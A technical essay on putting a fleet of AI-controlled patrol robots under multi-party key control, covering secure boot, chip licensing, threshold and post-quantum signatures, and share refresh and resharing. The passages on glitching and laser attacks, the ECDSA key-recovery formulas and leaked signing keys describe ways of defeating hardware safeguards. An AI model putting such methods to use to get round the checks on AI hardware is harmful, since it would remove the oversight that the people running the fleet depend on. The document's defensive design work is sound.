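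Some fine-tuning trains only a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. The secret add-on in Li and colleagues' experiment was 51 MB, which would cross a 1 Gbit/s link in under half a second, so no bandwidth limit would protect it. A stolen add-on is useless without the main weights, but a thief who has the main weights can train his own add-on.

### Does size protect the largest models?

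Leaks may matter less for very large models. A hypothetical 2 TB data-centre model would take about four and a half hours to copy over a 1 Gbit/s link and more than 18 days at a 10 Mbit/s limit. Holding it in memory would take 25 H100 chips with 80 GB each. If each set of 25 chips could direct 50 robots, a force of 2,000 would need 1,000 chips, along with power, cooling and technicians. A thief could not assemble all this unnoticed, and even a government might need a cooperative supplier.

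The robots' own 100 GB model has none of this protection. Two H100 chips could hold it, and with its weights rounded to 4 bits it would fit on a single good graphics card. A designer might therefore keep the main model in a data centre and let the robots call it by radio, so that no captured robot contains it. The force would then stop whenever an enemy jammed the signal, unless each robot also carried a smaller model, which could leak.

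A model's size is an obstacle only to someone who has to move it. A ruler who owns the data centre can run the readable copy where it is. He is limited by the number of people needed to keep the data centre running, not by cryptography. A copy taken from a single robot fits on a memory card, and it can run on the computers inside the other 1,999 robots unless their chips start only software that the key holders have signed.

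## Signing firmware by quorum and checking it at start-up

Encryption does not stop someone from loading a different model, or an unencrypted copy of the original, onto the patrol robots. To prevent this, the designer has to make the robots' chips refuse any software that the key holders have not signed. Engineers call this secure boot, and phones, games consoles and data-centre AI chips already use it.

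### How secure boot works

The process starts with a small program, the boot ROM, which the factory builds into the chip's circuits and nobody can change afterwards. The factory also burns the hash of a public key into fuses, tiny links that can change state only once. Fuses take up space, and a 32-byte hash is enough to identify a key of any length. A robot's computer would then start like this:

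1. The boot ROM loads the first piece of firmware, with a public key and a signature. It hashes the public key and compares the result with the fuses.
2. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature on the firmware.
3. It compares the firmware's version number with a counter that can only go up, and stops if the version is too old.
4. It starts the firmware, which checks the operating system in the same way. The operating system checks the robot's control program, and the control program checks the model.
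5. Each stage records the hash of the next before starting it, and the chip signs the record. The key holders examine this attestation before they release a key.

If an owner alters the model, it fails the last check, which the control program runs. If he removes that check, the operating system rejects the control program, and so on back to the boot ROM.

The counter in step 3 stops the owner from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw, but only if someone raises it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that a chip accepts any signed version above its counter. Suppose the holders sign version 12, find a flaw in it and then sign version 13. A robot whose counter still reads 11 will run version 12 for as long as its owner likes. Before renewing the lease, the holders should ask for an attestation that the counter has gone up.

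### Five signatures, or one signature made by five people

Secure boot normally checks one signature, from the manufacturer. The chip can demand a quorum by counting signatures. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the AI chips with a built-in security processor, give the logic for a k-of-n check:

1. Compute the hash of the new firmware.
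2. Take the submitted signatures one at a time, each with its signer's name. Skip any name that is not on the authorised list, and any name already counted.
3. Check the signature against that signer's public key. If it is valid, count the name.
4. Accept the firmware once k names have counted. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

The rule against duplicates stops one holder from submitting the same signature five times. But it only checks for repeated names, so an office whose key is listed under two names has two votes. The signatures cover only the firmware file, so the version number, expiry date and list of permitted robots have to be inside that file. The number k and the list of keys need the same protection as the firmware, because an owner who could edit them would set k to one and add his own key.

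The holders can instead produce one threshold signature. The chip checks it as an ordinary signature under one public key, so the chip needs no change. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026) compares these two methods with a third, in which a sealed device holds the whole key and signs after enough people approve.

| | Five separate signatures | One threshold signature | Sealed device that waits for five approvals |
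|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips accept it | No | Yes | Yes |
| One party could sign alone | No | No, if the key had no dealer | Yes, by breaking into the device |
| The signature shows who approved | Yes | No | No |
| Moving to a new type of signature | Each holder replaces his own key | The holders create a new joint key with a new protocol | The device gets a new key, and the approval step can stay |

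None of the design families that Porechna surveyed works on an unchanged chip, avoids relying on a single signer and also keeps its approval system when the signature type changes. Porechna does not claim that such a design is impossible. For the robots, the sealed device is the weakest choice because the owner could seize it. Separate signatures are the better choice for a designer who can specify a new chip, because they identify the holders who approved a bad version. Threshold signatures suit existing chips.

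### Licences for AI chips

A signature on firmware approves a program indefinitely. Under "offline licensing", approval expires, so a smuggled AI chip would stop working once its licence ran out. Two other teams had proposed the idea, and Petrie worked out a minimal design. In his design, a licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six days on a chip running at 2 GHz.

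The chip checks that the licence names it, that the signature is valid and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It records the number permanently, runs while counting down the licensed cycles, and halts at zero until it gets another licence. The chip needs no network connection, because the owner can deliver the file by any route.

The permanent record may limit how often the holders can renew a licence. Petrie suggests using spare fuses for it, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last more than eight years with monthly licences but less than two with weekly ones. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at each start and accept only a licence for that number, but this would require contacting the holders every time.

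These licences can require a quorum. Petrie mentions requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction such as two-thirds, so that one stolen key is not enough to issue one. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar licence, with the key held by a threshold of representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent. The chip enforces the budget, and people outside it judge whether the system has done harm.

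In the 2024 design, the regulators' public key is part of the firmware, and the manufacturer alone signs the firmware. Anyone with the manufacturer's key could therefore release a version that needs no licence, no matter how many regulators must sign a licence. An employee could also get around the licences by slipping a back door into the official version. The robots' key holders would have to control the firmware signature as well as the licences.

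Petrie's main argument for a firmware version was speed. He estimated three months for a proof of concept and, at best, deployment within a year, including on chips already sold. Nvidia's documentation suggested that its H100 had the necessary security features. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 also counts the operations it performs, and a licence could cap that number. Chips that never receive the update are a problem, though. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that AI chips without such features will stay in use through a long transition, and a ruler could buy those for his robots.

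Petrie concedes that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version, but thinks they might be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That difficulty would protect a force of 2,000 robots less, because a plotter who needs only 10% of them has to unlock just 200.

Licences can also force owners to install updates. In the flexHEG proposal, each licence can name the oldest firmware version allowed, and a chip running an older version stops. Licences could reach an isolated site through a one-way link that lets no data out. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the "baseline ruleset" for chips with expired rules had a security flaw, nobody could force the owner to replace the ruleset.

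### Thousands of small locks on one chip

Both designs so far depend on one or a few checks, which gives an attacker a clear target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip instead. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works independently of the others:

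1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero and it refuses to work.
2. It generates a 128-bit random number and sends it out to whoever issues licences.
3. It checks the signature on the licence that comes back, and that the licence is for its own number. Old licences are therefore useless.
4. It adds to its allowance, subtracts one for each operation and stops again at zero.

The public key is part of the circuit, and the block stores no secret that an attacker could read out. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, so Petrie estimates that a whole block needs under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

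An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Identical blocks could all share one flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing designs. Some blocks would use other signature types or symmetric keys, and some would use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each licence would have to reveal 50 of them. After 100 monthly licences, an attacker would know at most half the bits and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge a licence, which would take about a year at one guess per second.

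Most of the drawbacks lie outside the silicon itself. Chip designers would have to cooperate, and new hardware takes years to design and longer to displace the old. A faulty block could also stop legitimate use. Petrie mentions that each renewal sends out about 10 kB of random numbers, which might worry the owner of an isolated data centre. That figure fits a chip with roughly a thousand blocks, whereas one with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kB. At 160 kB per renewal, smuggling out 100 GB of weights would take about 625,000 renewals, and at 10 kB it would take 10 million.

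A quorum would find the number of licences harder to manage. If every block needs its own licence, one renewal for 2,000 robots takes 20 million signatures. At a millisecond each, that is more than five hours of computing for every holder's device. The blocks also need new licences whenever a robot restarts. A practical version would need a single signature to cover all the numbers from a chip, or from the whole fleet.

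Petrie mainly considers an adversary that is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion, trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case. A quorum lock must handle that harder case, but on fewer chips.

### Why a chip can skip a signature check

After checking a signature, the chip either continues or halts. If an attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power at that instant, the processor may skip an instruction or misread a result, and carry on as if the signature were valid. This is called voltage glitching, and Petrie and Aarne describe it as the most common kind of physical attack on secure boot. Designers defend against it by repeating important steps and comparing the results.

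In 2011 hackers defeated the Xbox 360 games console by sending its processor a very short reset pulse while it was comparing two hashes. The pulse was too short to restart the machine, but it made the comparison return a match.

The RP2350, an inexpensive microcontroller that Raspberry Pi released in 2024, has secure boot and circuits meant to detect glitches. The company offered $20,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from it and awarded the full prize to each of four entries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced*. One winner, Kévin Courdesses, attacked secure boot by hitting the chip with a laser just after it loaded the firmware and just before it computed the hash for the signature check, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency RP2350 Hacking Challenge results are in*. Outside the contest, Thomas Roth of the security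 firm Hextree got past the glitch detector, heise's *Raspberry Pi RP2350* reports.

A glitch that skips the signature check cannot also bypass encryption, because it cannot supply a key that the chip does not have. If a robot skips the check while its weights are still encrypted, it can run only the attacker's own software.

This holds only if the key is stored off the chip. Another winner of the RP2350 hacking challenge, Aedan Cullen, interfered with the power supply and read a secret from the chip's one-time memory. *Security through Transparency*, by Muench, Cullen and colleagues, shows that attackers could still induce faults and extract secrets despite the countermeasures. Encrypted firmware whose key is burned into the same chip is therefore much less secure than weights whose key the holders release.

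### Using both

Encryption and signature checks cover different attacks, so the robots need both.

| What the owner tries | Signature check only | Encryption only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch the start-up check and run the robots' own model | Works | Fails without the data key | Fails without the data key |
| Load a stolen readable copy or a different model | Fails unless he glitches each robot | Works | Fails unless he glitches each robot |
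| Install firmware that copies the data key once it arrives | Fails unless he glitches the robot | Works, if the holders do not check the firmware | Fails unless he also deceives the attestation |

The chip can compute its attestation key from a secret in its hardware and the hash of the firmware it has loaded. Altered firmware then produces a different key, which the holders' devices do not recognise, so they send nothing. An owner who glitches only the signature check gains little, because he would also have to make the chip record the hash of the approved firmware while running his own.

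Glitching every robot is laborious but possible. If a team needed an hour per robot, 20 teams could finish 2,000 robots in 100 hours. The signature check therefore delays an owner who has a readable copy, perhaps long enough for others to notice, but cannot stop him permanently.

Firmware can also be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne discuss an enclosure that derives a secret key from its own physical properties, such as the electrical characteristics of a mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh destroys the key, so the chip can no longer decrypt its firmware. But an attacker who obtained the unencrypted firmware once could unlock all their devices, and one disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

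### Signing keys that failed

Most of the best-known failures of secure boot had simpler causes than laser attacks. In 2023 criminals stole and published files from the computer maker MSI. Researchers found private keys for signing firmware among them, including some whose public halves were fixed in the hardware of machines already sold and could not be replaced. In 2024 researchers found that hundreds of computer models from several manufacturers had shipped with a firmware supplier's test key, whose name included the words "DO NOT TRUST" and whose private half had leaked.

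A quorum helps protect the signing key from theft, because no single file contains it. It doesn't help if a factory leaves a test key in the chip, because the robots would then accept anything signed with that key, whatever the seven holders decided.

Sony lost the PlayStation 3's signing key through faulty arithmetic. The signature type it used, ECDSA, needs a fresh secret number *u* for every signature. The signature on a file with hash h includes a value s = (h + R × d) ÷ u, where d is the private key and R is a public number calculated from u. All of this is modulo a fixed prime. Sony used the same u each time, so anyone with two signed files could subtract one equation from the other:

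- u = (h₁ − h₂) ÷ (s₁ − s₂)
- d = (s₁ × u − h₁) ÷ R

Hackers announced the flaw in December 2010. A quorum that makes threshold ECDSA signatures must generate u jointly and never reuse it. Otherwise, faulty software could reveal the whole key even if all seven holders behaved honestly.

The more recent failure, at AMD, was in how a chip recognises its maker's public key. AMD's processors accept signed patches to their microcode, the internal instructions that control them. Each patch carries a public key, and the processor compares a short fingerprint of that key with one it has stored. AMD computed the fingerprint with AES-CMAC, a function that is safe for this purpose only while its own key is secret. Google's researchers disclosed that AMD had used an example key from a NIST publication in its Zen processors, from the first generation to at least the fourth (Openwall, 2025). This let them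 make new public keys with the same fingerprint as AMD's and sign patches that the processors accepted.

One contributor to the oss-sec mailing list's *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* thread argued that AMD's real mistake was relying on a secret key at all, because any fixed key built into every processor would eventually leak, even if it were not an example key. The contributor said AMD should have used a true hash function, which needs no secret. AMD's fix changed the function. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports that an attacker needed administrator rights on the machine, which the robots' owner would have. In April 2026, Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) listed Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and warned that a complete fix still needed a firmware upgrade from each computer's manufacturer.

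This kind of flaw lets an attacker bypass the quorum by making the chip accept his own key as the holders' key. He can then sign firmware alone, without forging their signatures.

AMD could repair the flaw because its checking routine was changeable. Nintendo could not do the same when hackers found a flaw in the boot ROM of its Switch console in 2018, because nobody can alter that code in a finished chip. Putting a check into permanent circuitry stops the owner from changing it, but also stops the manufacturer from fixing any mistakes in it. The start-up checks on Microsoft's Xbox One, which went on sale in 2013, lasted more than ten years without a published break. Its engineers had assumed from the start that the console's owner would attack it with physical tools, which is also the right assumption for a quorum lock.

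### Who fixes the key in the chip

Whoever chooses the key in the fuses decides whose software the robot runs. Many chips for machines such as robots leave the factory with blank fuses, and the company that builds the machine burns in its own key. On data-centre AI chips, the chip maker usually chooses the key. If the government's arsenal burns the fuses, it could put its own key in some of the robots.

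Petrie avoids this step by making the key part of the pattern that the factory prints on every chip. A buyer then can't load a different key into a few chips, and auditors can take apart a sample and compare it with the published design. But the factory would need the quorum's public key before production, and because nobody could change that key, the robots would be tied to that quorum, whose holders would have to preserve the same private key for the life of the machines.

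Chips may also have several key slots, so that the maker can revoke a compromised key and move to a spare. The H100's documentation lists key revocation among its features. A quorum has to control the spare keys too, or the owner could revoke the quorum's key and switch to one of his own. The quorum also has to make sure the factory permanently disables the chip's test modes, which often skip signature checks.

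A government could still fit all 2,000 robots with new computers from a compliant factory, though that would be slow and hard to hide.

### Approvers who sign two versions

Key holders might publicly approve one version of the firmware and secretly sign another for a few hundred robots, and both would pass every check. A larger quorum makes this harder, because any two groups of k holders out of n share at least 2k − n members. Under a five-of-seven rule, at least three holders would have to sign both versions. Under four-of-seven, one would be enough. Under three-of-seven, the two groups need not overlap, so rival factions could each approve their own version without anyone acting dishonestly.

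If holders sign separately, anyone who finds both versions can see which holders signed both, whereas a threshold signature does not show who signed. A holder's own signature is enough to show that he signed a version, but Petrie and Aarne note that proving he did not sign something would probably need evidence from every device that contains his private key.

The numbered signatures that Aarne and Petrie suggest for states' signing keys would supply that evidence. If a holder's device has issued signatures 41 and 43 and he can't produce 42, he has to explain the gap. The numbering doesn't help if he has a copy of the key outside the device. The robots could also accept only firmware that comes with proof of its entry in a public log, so that a secret version would not start. The log's operators could still make a false entry for the plotters, so they should be independent of the holders.

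### Quantum-resistant signatures by quorum

A large quantum computer could also forge elliptic-curve and RSA signatures. This is less urgent than the threat to encrypted weights, because a forger gains nothing by copying files before the computer exists. But nobody can change a key type that is fixed in a robot's circuits, so a robot bought in 2026 and used until 2046 needs signatures that will be safe for all twenty years.

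NIST has standardised two quantum-resistant signature schemes, the lattice-based ML-DSA and the hash-based SLH-DSA, but both standards describe a single signer. Porechna notes that an executive order of June 2026 set deadlines for US agencies to move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Organisations that split their signing keys therefore have to choose among less mature methods.

ML-DSA is awkward to split because the signer makes a trial signature and discards it if it would reveal something about the private key. Deciding whether to discard it requires the private key, so holders who each have only a share must decide together, usually over many rounds of messages. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) lists one scheme that needs 16 to 29 rounds per signature, one that needs 14 rounds per attempt, and one that needs three rounds but works only for a handful of signers. Its own scheme needs one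 round with the help of an enclave, or two without.

Quorum signing is fast enough for firmware. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports that a three-of-five signature took between 5.8 and 22.1 milliseconds in tests, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for a single signer. Checking the signature takes the same time as it does with a single signer. Two other conditions in TALUS matter more for the robots than speed.

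The version without an enclave needs at least 2k − 1 holders, or nine when k = 5. On the earlier 5% figures, five-of-nine raises the risk of misuse from 0.0006% to about 0.0033% and lowers the risk of a lockout from 0.38% to the same 0.0033%. It also means that two conflicting firmware versions could both reach the quorum if only one holder signed both.

Kao and Chang also require a new key after about 16,000 signatures, because each signature leaks a little information. If every robot got its own monthly licence, 2,000 robots would reach that limit in eight months, and chips with a fixed key could not accept the replacement. A single monthly licence listing the whole fleet would need only 12 signatures a year, so reaching the limit would take more than 1,000 years.

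Hash-based signatures are even harder to split among several signers. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini, 2026) describes a method for an older type, which has a limited supply of keys that can each be used only once. A trusted dealer assigns each possible group of signers its own keys and splits them among the group's members, so that no two groups use the same key. A five-of-seven quorum has 21 possible groups, so a supply of 1,024 keys gives each group 48. However, a quorum lock is supposed to work without a trusted dealer. The method is also not feasible for SLH-DSA, because there would be far too many shares to store.

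Porechna found no complete way to make SLH-DSA signatures jointly without a dealer. A research preview called PRAWNS is meant to let a quorum produce ordinary hash-based signatures, but it leaves open how to create the key without a dealer. It also requires k to exceed (n + f) ÷ 2, where f is the number of corrupt holders, which is the same overlap rule that limits double signing. A five-of-seven quorum therefore tolerates two corrupt holders.

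Counting separate signatures avoids these problems because each holder signs alone with a standard method. An SLH-DSA signature is about 7,856 to 17,088 bytes, so five total 39 to 85 kB. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) describes this as impractical for a busy payment network but well suited to rare, important signatures such as those of root keys. For firmware that the holders sign once a month, the size hardly matters. However, the designer has to include the check when the chip is made. If a chip accepts only elliptic-curve or RSA signatures at start-up, no arrangement among the holders can make its check quantum-resistant.

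Holders who sign separately can also switch to quantum-resistant signatures one at a time. Until they have all switched, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge the signatures of those who have not. If four of the seven still use elliptic curves, the attacker needs only one real signature to reach five. The chip should therefore require five quantum-resistant signatures as soon as five holders can make them.

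## Renewing shares, replacing holders and recovering from loss

The patrol robots may serve for ten years or more, and few of the seven key holders will stay in office that long. Some will retire or die, one may lose his device, and a thief will have years to collect shares one at a time. The holders have three remedies, which people often confuse.

| Operation | What changes | What stays the same | Threat it answers |
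|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh | Every share | The key, the holders and the threshold | A thief who collects shares slowly |
| Resharing | The holders and, if they wish, the threshold | The key | Death, retirement, a holder the others no longer trust |
| Re-keying | The key, and the weights have to be encrypted again | Possibly the holders | Someone who may already have the key |

Refreshing and resharing require only that the holders exchange messages. The public key stays the same, so the robots need no update. Re-keying means sending a new 100 GB file to each of 2,000 robots, which would take about 18 days over a single 1 Gbit/s link. For the firmware key, it also means putting a new public key in every chip, which may be impossible.

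After re-keying, someone who has the old key and a copy of the old ciphertext can still read the model, so the new key fully protects only the next model.

### Refreshing the shares

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) showed how holders can replace all their shares without changing or assembling the key. Each holder picks a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0, computes its value at every holder's number, and sends the other holders their values. Each holder then adds all the values for his number, including the one he computed himself, to his old share and erases the old share. Because every polynomial is zero at x = 0, the key stays the same.

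In the two-of-three example, the shares 1, 9 and 6 lie on the line 4 + 8x modulo 11, and the key is 4. The holders could refresh them like this:

| | Polynomial | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From holder 1 | 3x | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| From holder 2 | 9x | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| From holder 3 | 4x | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Sum modulo 11 | 5x | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Old share | 4 + 8x | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| New share | 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |

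Suppose a thief copied holder 1's share, which was 1, before the refresh and holder 3's share, which was 10, after it. Combining them with the interpolation weights 7 and 5 gives 7 × 1 + 5 × 10 = 57, which is 2 modulo 11, not the secret, 4. The two holders' new shares, 6 and 10, still recover the secret, since 7 × 6 + 5 × 10 = 92, which is 4 modulo 11.

A saboteur could change the key by dealing a polynomial that is not zero at x = 0. The holders catch this with Feldman's commitments. Holder 1 publishes 2³ = 8, and holder 3, who received 9, checks that 2⁹ and 8³ both equal 6 modulo 23. If holder 1 had dealt 1 + 3x, holder 3 would have received 10 and the check would have failed.

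Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. With a weekly refresh, a thief has one week, instead of five years, to break into enough places. For the robots, suppose that each year a thief has a 5% chance of copying any given share. After ten years without a refresh, he has a 9.7% chance of having at least five of the seven shares. If the holders refresh the shares every year, his chance over the ten years is about 0.006%.

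The 1995 proof assumes a secure start, a common clock, an announcement channel that nobody can block, and an attacker who controls fewer than half the holders in any period. A holder the attacker controls during a refresh counts toward that limit in both the period before and the period after. A five-of-seven lock needs a refresh protocol designed for a dishonest majority, just as it needed one to create the key. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel later found attacks on the proactive schemes of their time and proposed repairs, so a designer should not copy the original scheme unchanged.

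The most important assumption is that holders erase their old shares. Five old shares from the same period still give the private key, which unwraps every model wrapped under that public key, old or new. In *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) note that refreshing cannot be secure on ordinary computers without erasure. They propose a method that uses quantum computation, so it does not help a designer today.

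Holders cannot prove that they have erased their old shares, but the lock does not need all of them to be honest. If three of the seven erase their old shares, and no thief copied them first, only four remain, one fewer than the lock requires. Each refresh therefore depends on three reliable erasures. Those erasures have to cover backups of the holders' devices, because a forgotten tape with five shares from the same quarter could open the lock at any later time.

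### Moving the key to new holders

The holders can pass the key to a different group, with a different threshold, without ever assembling it. *Pivot* (2026), a design for another kind of threshold service, describes the usual method. Each member of a quorum of the old holders multiplies their share by their interpolation weight and splits the result among the new holders, each of whom adds up the pieces received to get a new share.

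Suppose holders 1 and 3, with the refreshed shares 6 and 10, want to move the key to five people, any three of whom can act:

1. Holder 1 computes 7 × 6 = 42, which leaves 9. He splits the 9 with the polynomial 9 + 2x + x².
2. Holder 3 computes 5 × 10 = 50, which leaves 6. He splits the 6 with 6 + 4x + 5x².
3. The new holders add their two pieces and get 5, 7, 10, 3 and 8. These lie on 4 + 6x + 6x², so the key is still 4.

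If holder 3 had split a 7 instead of his 6, the new shares would have been consistent with one another, but they would have encoded the wrong key, 5, and the weights would have been unreadable. *Pivot* therefore requires each old holder to prove that the number he splits comes from his certified share.

The old shares 6 and 10 still open the key, although the new rule requires three people. aragirtas gives an example in a report on the forum of Obol, which deals with split keys for cryptocurrency validators. Four operators share a key that any three of them can use, and one is malicious. The group later replaces two of the honest operators. If those two kept their old shares, they and the malicious operator can rebuild the key, even though the current group has a higher threshold.

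A departing holder also cannot safely just give his share to his successor. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) describes an attacker who corrupts two people in the old group and two in the new one. Each group can tolerate two, but together the four have three different shares, enough to open the key. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) solves this by raising the threshold during the handover, in this example from three shares to five. For a five-of-seven lock, the same step would require nine shares, but there are only seven holders. The robots' holders would do better to deal fresh polynomials, as in *Pivot*, and to meet in person for the handover.

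### Rebuilding a lost share

Suppose holder 2 loses his share, 8. If the other two sent him theirs, he could calculate the key. In Herzberg and colleagues' method, the other two disguise their shares with polynomials that are zero at the lost share's position.

Holder 1 picks 3(x − 2) and holder 3 picks 4(x − 2). Each sends the other the value of his polynomial at the other's number. Each then adds the two values for his own number to his share, modulo 11, so holder 1's 6 becomes 10 and holder 3's 10 becomes 6. They send these sums to holder 2. Since 2 is halfway between 1 and 3, he averages them and gets 8, his old share. If he tries to calculate the key from the same sums, he gets 7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100, which is 1 modulo 11, instead of the key, 4.

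Rebuilding a lost share takes as many holders as opening the lock. Moti Yung, who co-wrote the 1995 paper, could not use its method to rebuild his lost part of the IACR election key, because using that key required all three parts.

Rebuilding lost shares every year greatly reduces the risk of locking the robots permanently, which happens once three of the seven shares are lost. If each holder has a 5% chance a year of losing his share, the risk over ten years is 58% without rebuilding and 3.7% with it.

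### A network that reshares every quarter

The drand network, which shows how this works in practice, publishes random numbers that anyone can check, for uses such as lotteries. The members of the coalition that runs it, the League of Entropy, hold shares of one signing key. Each random number comes from a threshold signature, so no small group can predict the next one. According to *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet* (Romailler, 2023), the network had 23 nodes in October 2023, and predicting the numbers required 12 of 22 to collude. It produced a number every 30 seconds, and a faster service produced one every three seconds.

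drand's *Security Model* recommends resharing often, even among the same members. At least a threshold of the old group and a threshold of the new one must be online and honest. The members still reshare every three months, and in August 2026 Filecoin (2026), a storage network that depends on drand, announced $31,000 to support that work and the servers that distribute the numbers.

Resharing keeps the public key, so users need not notice it. In December 2020, drand's attempt to grow its network from 18 nodes to 22 failed because of a bug, but the network kept producing random numbers (*Mainnet resharing ceremony*, 2020). The members completed the change a week later. They had restarted the network from scratch in July 2020, with planned downtime.

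The operators' own status page showed 100% uptime for drand's main network over the 90 days to the end of February 2026. Much of the test network, however, stopped for about 45 minutes during a software upgrade on 21 February 2024, and the members abandoned a resharing. Romailler (2024), in *Retro on the drand testnet outage of Feb 21, 2024*, explains that the test network had already shrunk from 12 nodes to eight in nine months, leaving it one node above its threshold of seven. Two nodes had failed to finish the previous ceremony, one had missed an upgrade, and a new employee had overwritten another node's keys by mistake.

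That loss rate is much higher than 5% a year. The losses happened on a test network, where operators presumably take less care, but nobody was attacking it. Romailler also reports "ceremony fatigue" among members after many meetings in one year. The next version of the software lets them join a ceremony at any time within a week.

drand has also retired a key. In 2023 the members voted to shut down a faster service called fastnet because its signatures did not follow a technical standard. Romailler (2023), in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*, warned that they would delete their shares, so nobody would be able to open messages locked until after the shutdown. The plan first cut the service from 21 nodes with a threshold of 11 to 14 with a threshold of eight, which made a conspiracy easier during the last months. Holders who retire a robot key should keep the full quorum until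 the end.

### A calendar for the seven holders

The procedures below would suit the patrol robots. Removing a holder takes the agreement of five of the other six, so that he cannot vote on his own removal.

| Event | Who may start the change | Who must approve | What the holders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | Any holder | At least five take part | Refresh, and rebuild the shares of anyone absent |
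| An office changes hands | The departing holder or his institution | Five of the other six | Reshare to the successor before the departure |
| A share is lost | Its holder, or anyone who cannot reach him | Five of the other six | Rebuild it on a new device, then refresh at once |
| A holder is under duress | Any other holder | Any three can block renewal; five of the other six can replace him | Let the lease expire, then reshare without him |
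| The ruler dismisses a holder | Any other holder, never the ruler | Five of the other six, after a court has reviewed the dismissal | Leave his share valid until they agree |

The holders should treat a lost share as stolen, because they cannot tell the difference. Refreshing the shares immediately makes the missing one useless unless a thief can combine it with four others from the same quarter.

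A holder under threat cannot openly warn the others. His device could accept a second PIN that produces a normal answer and secretly alerts the other holders. The answer should be correct, because the proof that accompanies each partial decryption would reveal a wrong one to whoever is threatening him. A ruler who controls the network can block the alert, so the holders should also meet regularly in person and treat an unexplained absence as an alarm. These measures don't help if the ruler seizes five holders on the same night, so the holders should live far apart.

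A holder's share still works after he is dismissed. If the police seize his device but cannot get his PIN, the ruler gains nothing. In a five-of-seven lock, three such seizures leave too few shares to open the lock, so the robots stop when the lease ends, which hurts a ruler who needs them. But if each share passes to the next person in the office, the ruler can get the key by replacing five holders with people loyal to him.

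The holders' devices can enforce stricter rules, such as a 90-day wait or a vote of all seven to lower the threshold. But any five holders who extract their shares can bypass these rules by rebuilding the key without the devices.

### Why the power to appoint defeats the threshold

In drand version 2, released in June 2024, a programming mistake let any member's computer send commands to the others as if it were their operator. A rogue member could have started a resharing that expelled some of the others, accepted it on everyone's behalf, and repeated this with lower thresholds until only his own computers were left and he had the whole key. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, says a member reported the flaw in February 2025 and the developers released a fix the next day. He is confident that nobody used it against a major network, because the expulsions would have been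 obvious.

The threshold signatures themselves worked correctly. The attacker did not need the agreement of 12 members, because he could decide who the members were.

A ruler who appoints key holders can do the same thing slowly and legally. If his appointee takes over the seat automatically, he needs nobody's consent, and five vacancies give him a quorum. If the existing holders must approve each appointee, his first appointment needs the votes of five independent holders, but each loyal holder he adds reduces that number by one:

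| Loyal holders already in place | Independent votes needed for the next appointment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |

Independent holders who mean to resist should therefore do so early, when the request looks most harmless, because once he has four, he needs only one compliant holder.

Fixed terms delay a ruler from gaining control of the key holders but do not prevent it. With seven-year terms and one vacancy a year, a president who fills every vacancy has appointed three holders after three years, enough to block the system, and five after five years. It is safer to divide the appointments among several institutions that the ruler does not control, so that none fills more than two seats.

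The holders can also limit how quickly they are replaced. Oasis' *keymanager secret sharing*, a design document for a blockchain network, allows a handover only when enough time has passed since the last one and enough candidates have applied. If the robots' holders replaced at most one person a quarter, a ruler would need at least a year to get from his first appointment to his fifth, which would give courts, journalists and the remaining holders time to react.

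### Recovery copies

A government will want a spare key in case several holders die together. But every copy in escrow, meaning in the care of a third party, gives an attacker another way to get the key, and a single notary with the whole key would be as weak a point as an officer with an emergency key. Keeping copies of the holders' shares instead is little better unless different people guard them. After each refresh, the old copies can no longer replace a single lost share, but any five from the same quarter can still reconstruct the key.

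A cleaner method is to encrypt two copies of the data key when the engineer encrypts a model, one for the seven holders and one for a separate recovery group with its own public key. The second copy adds almost nothing to a 100 GB file, and nobody has to copy a share. If the main group loses three shares, the recovery group can release the data key to an approved enclave, which encrypts the weights again for a new set of holders.

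The recovery group needs at least the same quorum. On the earlier figures of a 5% chance that any one person is corrupt or unavailable, the choice looks like this:

| Recovery arrangement | Risk that one group can misuse the lock | Risk that neither group can open it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
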